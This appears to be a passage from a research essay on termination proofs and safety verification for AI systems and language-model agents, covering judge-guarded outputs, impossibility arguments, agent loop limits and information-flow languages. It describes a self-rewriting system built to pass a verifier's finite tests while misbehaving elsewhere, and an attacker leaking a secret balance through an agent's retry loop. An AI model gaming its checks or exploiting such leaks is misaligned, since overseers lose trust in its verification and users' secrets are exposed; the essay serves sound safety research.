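For unlimited inputs, the other half of the proposal by Melo and colleagues has to do the work. One of their designs puts the judge inside the system:

```
guarded input  =  model input    if the judge accepts that output
                  default        otherwise
```

If the judge accepts the default for every input, every output of this system is acceptable, whatever the model does. The two-line proof requires no analysis of the model.

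The model doesn't have to be written in a total language either, because a timer can stop it and trigger the default, so the user still gets an answer. The judge makes sure that the answer is acceptable.

A system built this way is useless if it returns the default too often, and there may be no safe default. For example, "wait" is a bad choice for a robot that is blocking a fire exit. The judge may also miss harm that builds up over several outputs. If it checks only the weight of each parcel, it won't detect that the robot is putting fifty of them on one weak shelf. Melo and colleagues recognise a version of this problem when they warn that placing a halting model in an outer loop can remove both guarantees.

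Developers can also prove a property for a family of systems at once. The proof that the delivery robot never goes north of row 3 works for any start and any two destinations in rows 0 to 3. Those rows contain 40 cells, so the proof covers 1,600 pairs of destinations. It also holds on a larger grid.

Developers must still reject some harmless systems. One example is a program that checks whether its input is a proof of 0 = 1 in the developers' theory and outputs 1 if so. The program is harmless if the theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency, so the developers can't use it to prove the program harmless.

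### Gumbau's objections

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies directly to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau accepts that exhaustive search can decide a property of one finite system, though it may take an enormous amount of computation, but argues that a general AI system needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might run in. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can decide which logical statements are true in all finite structures. The proof describes a machine's run as a grid of times and memory cells. The machine must halt for there to be a finite grid that fits this description and ends with the machine stopping.

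This rules out a general procedure but not a proof about a particular design. The argument about row 3 already covers grids of every finite size.

Gumbau's second result concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose a rule turns each program into its successor. If the rule meets certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the next change will alter its safety status. Gumbau proves this by applying Rice's theorem to the property "safe before the change if and only if safe after it".

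One of the conditions involves a program that never returns anything. A total language has no such program, and Rice's theorem doesn't hold there, so Gumbau's proof doesn't carry over. But the same difficulty arises in a total language. Suppose 1 is the only harmful output, and let the function c take a number n and output 2 if the program p halts within n steps and 0 otherwise. This function is safe because it never outputs 1. Now let Φ replace every output of 2 with 1. The changed function is safe if and only if p runs forever, so no procedure can decide, for every total program known to be safe, whether it will still be safe after this change.

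A result about all programs doesn't rule out a proof about a particular one, so it doesn't support Gumbau's conclusion that lasting safety can be guaranteed only for a system whose behaviour eventually stops changing. If the delivery robot rewrites itself every night to switch its customer between (7, 3) and (2, 1), its behaviour never stops changing, but it never goes north of row 3. Gumbau accepts that the theorem no longer applies if Φ may make only a small, fixed set of changes, which reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. A restricted language doesn't by itself limit Φ in this way, so developers would also have to restrict the changes or require a proof for each one.

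Another theorem concerns verifiers that test a system on finitely many inputs. Suppose the verifier tests inputs 0 to t at stage t. A system can rewrite itself so that version t behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others, so every version passes despite being unsafe. The theorem assumes that the verifier has access only to the system's behaviour. A proof checker avoids this limitation because it takes the program and a proof as input, and a finite proof by induction can cover infinitely many inputs.

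Gumbau also argues that using one AI system to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because any adequate supervisor would be as hard to verify as the system it supervises. But a proof checker can be much simpler than the systems it approves. Although an agent may have trouble trusting a successor that uses the same proof system, the runtime can prevent the agent from modifying the checker.

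### What each side has to assume

The impossibility arguments depend on a system that can run arbitrary programs and a checker that must never make a mistake or answer "don't know". *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly assumes that general AI will have to be a "sufficiently expressive" formal system. An agent written in a total language can still meet this assumption, because it can run any program one step at a time. To prevent this, developers would have to limit its memory or the programs it accepts. They could also tolerate errors by the checker. Alfonseca and colleagues allow that its error rate might be made as small as we like, though never zero.

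CSER's reply works only if developers can find a safety proof for the particular system they want to build. Pythagoras's theorem shows that some statements have proofs, but it isn't evidence that a large neural network has a manageable proof of safety. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) accepts that the impossibility results describe worst cases and don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but still doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions.

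The essay *Paradigms for computation* notes that people once argued from Gödel's theorems that computers could never do mathematics, which they now do. It suggests that such limits may apply to fixed programs but not to machines that learn. It also expresses doubt that we will ever understand how trained networks work. If we never do, developers may lack the proofs CSER's approach requires, even where no theorem rules them out.

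Melo and colleagues need either finite inputs or a proof by construction, and a judge in both cases. Großmann gives an example of how hard the judge would be to write. An AI system helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind, which seems harmless. Later, a new pathogen emerges that relies on a similar interaction, and the same help could now be dangerous. To refuse the original request for the right reason, the judge would have needed information about a pathogen that might not yet have existed.

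## What do termination guarantees do for agents built on language models?

The typical AI agent today is a program that calls a language model in a loop. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes the model as a machine that keeps adding symbols to its input until it writes a special end token. The work needed for each token depends only on the length of the text so far. The model might never write the end token, but developers cap the length of its output. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, a model call is structural recursion on the number 10,000, so it always ends.

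An agent can run forever even if each of its model calls and tool calls finishes quickly. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that a single transformer with finite precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length. They then added a memory and a few simple tools, and put the model calls in a loop. In each round, one call decides whether to stop, another works out the next step, and a tool writes the result to memory. They can build an agent of this kind to imitate any Turing machine, one step per round, so the agent runs forever if the machine does.

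Developers have good reason to keep the loop. When Qiao and colleagues tested three models on expressions with 30 operations, looping agents answered correctly 18 to 35 percentage points more often than single calls did.

### Turn limits are fuel

OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the loop in its agent toolkit. The toolkit calls the model, and if the reply is a final answer, the loop ends. If the model hands the task to another agent, the toolkit switches to that agent and calls it. If the model requests tools, the toolkit runs them, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. A run that exceeds the `max_turns` limit stops with an error.

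Anthropic's toolkit lets developers set a similar limit on turns and another on dollars spent. If they set neither, "the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own", according to the documentation.

These limits are fuel, and running out can waste the work already done. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reports that an agent hit its limit after apparently completing some work, but the developer could not retrieve the output, and trying again raised the same error. A toolkit could instead return the unfinished conversation, as a delay type would, and let the developer inspect or continue it.

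Limiting each agent's turns doesn't guarantee termination if agents can call each other. Suppose a booking agent uses its first turn to call a routing agent, which uses its first turn to call a new booking agent, and so on. If every new agent gets its own ten turns, none exceeds its limit, but the chain never ends.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) rules out endless chains of agent calls in its formal model by giving every call a depth. An agent can make calls only at depths below its own, and a call at depth 0 fails immediately. If each agent also has a turn limit, each step either lowers the depth or keeps it the same and uses up a turn. The pair therefore decreases lexicographically, as the arguments of Ackermann's function do. The total number of turns can still be large. With three levels of agents, ten turns per agent and a new call on every turn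 above the lowest level, it is 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110.

### Infinite agentic loops

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched published agents for "infinite agentic loops", which are loops not subject to any limit. Such a loop can keep calling models, tools or other agents, or keep adding to the agent's stored state, as long as the replies it gets cause it to continue.

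One of their examples is in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again. If the model keeps returning empty replies, the program keeps calling it, with a longer conversation each time.

Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads a project's code without running it:

1. It translates the code into a common format that covers eight agent toolkits. Many loops don't look like loops in the source code, because the developer only registers the agents and the toolkit passes control between them.
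2. It draws a graph of which actions can lead to which others, and finds the cycles.
3. It keeps the cycles that a running agent can reach and that repeat a costly action or add to stored state.
4. It discards any cycle with an effective limit. A turn limit on an inner agent doesn't count if an outer loop can call that agent forever, and neither does an exit that depends on the model's reply.
5. GPT-5.5 filters out candidates that look harmless, and people review the rest.

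Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 projects. It found 340 candidate loops, of which 74 passed the filter. Reviewers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects, or less than 1% of those scanned. The true share is higher, because the reviewers found seven more loops among the alerts from two simpler methods.

Of the 68 loops, 65 could run up charges for model calls and tie up the model for other users. Nineteen could fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and five could use up the request allowance of an outside service. The reviewers inferred these effects from the code and did not measure them.

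IAL-Scan accepts a loop unless it detects a problem. A termination checker accepts a loop only if it can prove that the loop ends, so it would have rejected all 68 loops, as well as the seven that IAL-Scan missed, until somebody added a limit. It might also have rejected the six loops that IAL-Scan flagged by mistake, because their limits were hard to find. One of them relied on a toolkit's default limit of three rounds.

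### A language with only limited loops

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, builds the limit into the language. λ_A is a small typed language for combining model calls and tools, and its only loop takes a number of rounds:

```
fix 0       body x  =  x
fix (n + 1) body x  =  body (fix n body) x
```

The body receives the current state x and a function that continues the loop with one fewer round. In a typical agent, the body calls the model, runs the tool the model chose, and either returns a result or continues.

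Liu proves that a well-typed agent either returns a value of the right type or fails a check the developer added. Liu also proves that the loop ends within n rounds if every model call and tool call ends. A third theorem limits the total cost to n times the cost of the most expensive call, so an agent with a 20-round limit and calls of at most one cent spends at most 20 cents. Liu's tests allow for two calls per round, one to the model and one to a tool, which doubles the limit. A research agent with a 20-round limit made 15 of the 40 calls it was allowed.

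The last two theorems also assume that the body continues the loop at most once per round, which the type rules don't enforce. If the body continues the loop twice in every round, a limit of 20 allows 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 rounds. The agent still terminates, but the cost limit is wrong.

A λ_A loop that runs out of rounds returns its current state as though it had finished. McBride's fuelled programs return "no answer yet" instead, so the caller can tell an answer from an interrupted attempt.

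Liu also checked 835 agent configuration files from GitHub, and 94.1% lacked something that λ_A requires, such as instructions for the model. Many projects supply the missing part in Python, so an incomplete file doesn't mean that the agent was broken. In a sample of 50 reported errors, 27 were genuine.

Liu's figures on stopping are more useful here. Of the files, 483 had no tool for ending the run. The toolkit provided its own stopping rule for 300 of these, and another 95 capped the number of rounds. Liu could detect no stopping mechanism in the remaining 88, about 11% of all the files. Hou and colleagues' much lower figure is better evidence of how often agents have this fault, because they confirmed each case by reading the project's code.

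### What a round limit proves

A termination theorem for an agent may establish very little. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) studies a loop in which one model call drafts an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises it. Shrivastava proves that the loop halts within a set number of rounds, whatever the drafts contain, because a counter goes up by one each round and the program stops when it reaches the limit.

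An earlier version of the project made a much stronger claim, that the drafts must converge on a single stable answer. Shrivastava withdrew it because nothing supported its main assumption about how language models revise text.

The experiment compared several stopping rules on the same drafts for 60 questions. One rule stops when the draft's meaning has barely changed for two rounds in a row, as measured by a separate program that turns text into lists of numbers. The full version also has a model score every draft and stops when the score no longer improves.

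| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens used, compared with six rounds | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6 | – | 0.670 |
| Always three rounds | 3 | 53% fewer | 0.671 |
| Draft stops changing | 3.9 | 38% fewer | 0.666 |
| Full version, with scoring | 2.4 | 129% more | 0.666 |
| First draft only | 1 | 86% fewer | 0.700 |
| Best draft, chosen with hindsight | 2.7 | 170% more | 0.785 |

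Every rule in the table terminates, but among the practical rules, the highest token use was about 16 times the lowest. Keeping the first draft used the fewest tokens and scored highest of these rules, though its lead over six rounds could be due to chance. The last row shows that better drafts often existed, but none of the practical rules could find them.

These results may not carry over to harder work. The questions had short answers that often needed only one draft, and the same small 8-billion-parameter model wrote and scored the drafts.

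### Code that the agent writes

Many agents also write and run short programs. If one hangs, a turn limit doesn't help, because the agent is stuck inside a single turn. A timer can stop the program, or developers could have the agent write in a total language.

The delivery company's agent might write scripts like these:

| Task | What a total language would require |
|---|---|
| Add up the weights of today's parcels | nothing extra, because the list is finite |
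| Fetch every page of a customer's orders | a maximum number of pages, because the server could always offer another |
| Wait for a payment to clear | a maximum number of checks |
| Run a program that a customer sent | a step limit |
| Answer customers' requests indefinitely | codata |

A total language would exclude only scripts that must wait or search without limit before they return anything. For the payment, the agent could write

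```
wait 0       =  "not cleared yet"
wait (n + 1) =  "cleared"    if the payment has cleared
                wait n       otherwise
```

With one check a minute and n set to 60, the script stops after about an hour. The agent can then decide on its next turn whether to wait again, so the turn limit also limits how many times it can wait. The script can still hang if the payment service never responds to a check.

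In Zhou and colleagues' system, agents write programs in Haskell, and a type checker examines each one before it runs. The checker can, for example, reject any program that would add a bibliography entry without fetching it from a trusted database. Haskell allows endless loops, so a program that passes the check may still run forever. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the system could be extended to guarantee termination.

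Their tests give some indirect evidence that models could cope with a total language. In 2,688 runs on workplace messaging tasks, models had to rewrite a program because it failed the type check an average of only 0.13 times per run, and they ran out of attempts in seven runs. Without security rules, the agents completed 14 to 18 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, while CaMeL, a rival system for controlling agents, completed 13 to 17. With security rules, the agents completed 8 to 10 and CaMeL 4 to 6. The strict type checker therefore seems to have reduced task completion much less than the security rules did.

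A termination proof can be harder to supply than a correct type. GPT-5.6 Sol needed about an hour for each LeanPlan heuristic, which would be far too long for a script that runs once. But the LeanPlan proofs covered more than termination, and scripts that go through a list or count down from a limit need no separate termination proof.

The design would need one change to work with a total language. Zhou and colleagues prove that any rule the language enforces on ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. Their proof assumes the language contains a function that can check and run any program the agent writes in that same language. A total language can't contain such a function, by the diagonal argument. The agent would have to write its scripts in a smaller total language, or the runtime would have to run them instead of a function in the language.

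### Secrets that leak when a program stops

Some security guarantees hold only for programs that finish. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a language for agents that attaches a label to every value. The label records whether the value is secret and whether it came from an untrusted source, and it follows the value through computations and conversations with a model. The main theorem, checked in Lean, is roughly that secrets can't affect public outputs, even when the agent writes and runs its own code. However, a secret may still affect whether the program finishes.

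Suppose an agent runs this program, where the balance is secret and the message is public:

```
if balance > 1000 then loop forever
send "done"
```

Anyone waiting for the message learns something about the balance. LLMbda allows such programs because it has unrestricted recursion.

A termination checker alone wouldn't remove the problem, because LLMbda also stops a program that is about to break a security rule, and whether this happens can depend on a secret. For the full guarantee, a developer would have to show that the program neither loops forever nor fails a security check, whatever the secret is. Garby and colleagues prove that the public outputs then have exactly the same probabilities for every value of the secret. Otherwise, the probabilities under two secrets can differ by at most the average of the program's chances of not finishing under each. If a program fails to finish 1%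 of the time with one secret and 3% with another, the probability of any public result differs by at most 2 percentage points.

One yes-or-no answer may do little harm, but an agent that retries failed programs can reveal many. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL tracks secrets inside each attempt but not in the loop that starts the next one. An attacker could use each attempt to test whether the balance is above some number, by seeing whether CaMeL blocks the attempt. Twenty such answers are enough to find any whole-dollar balance below $1,048,576.

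The agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda keeps its retry loop inside the language, where the labels also cover error messages. It first practises on a simulated bank, so failed attempts don't touch real data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 runs of banking tasks, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its security rules on.

LLMbda programs may run forever, so their interpreter, which is written in Lean, takes fuel. Garby and colleagues proved that the interpreter gives every result with the right probability if it has enough fuel and the model's replies follow the assumed probabilities.

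The theorem covers a program's output but not its running time, even for programs that always finish. If we replaced "loop forever" with an hour of pointless computation, the program would always finish, but anyone who timed it could still learn whether the balance was above 1,000.
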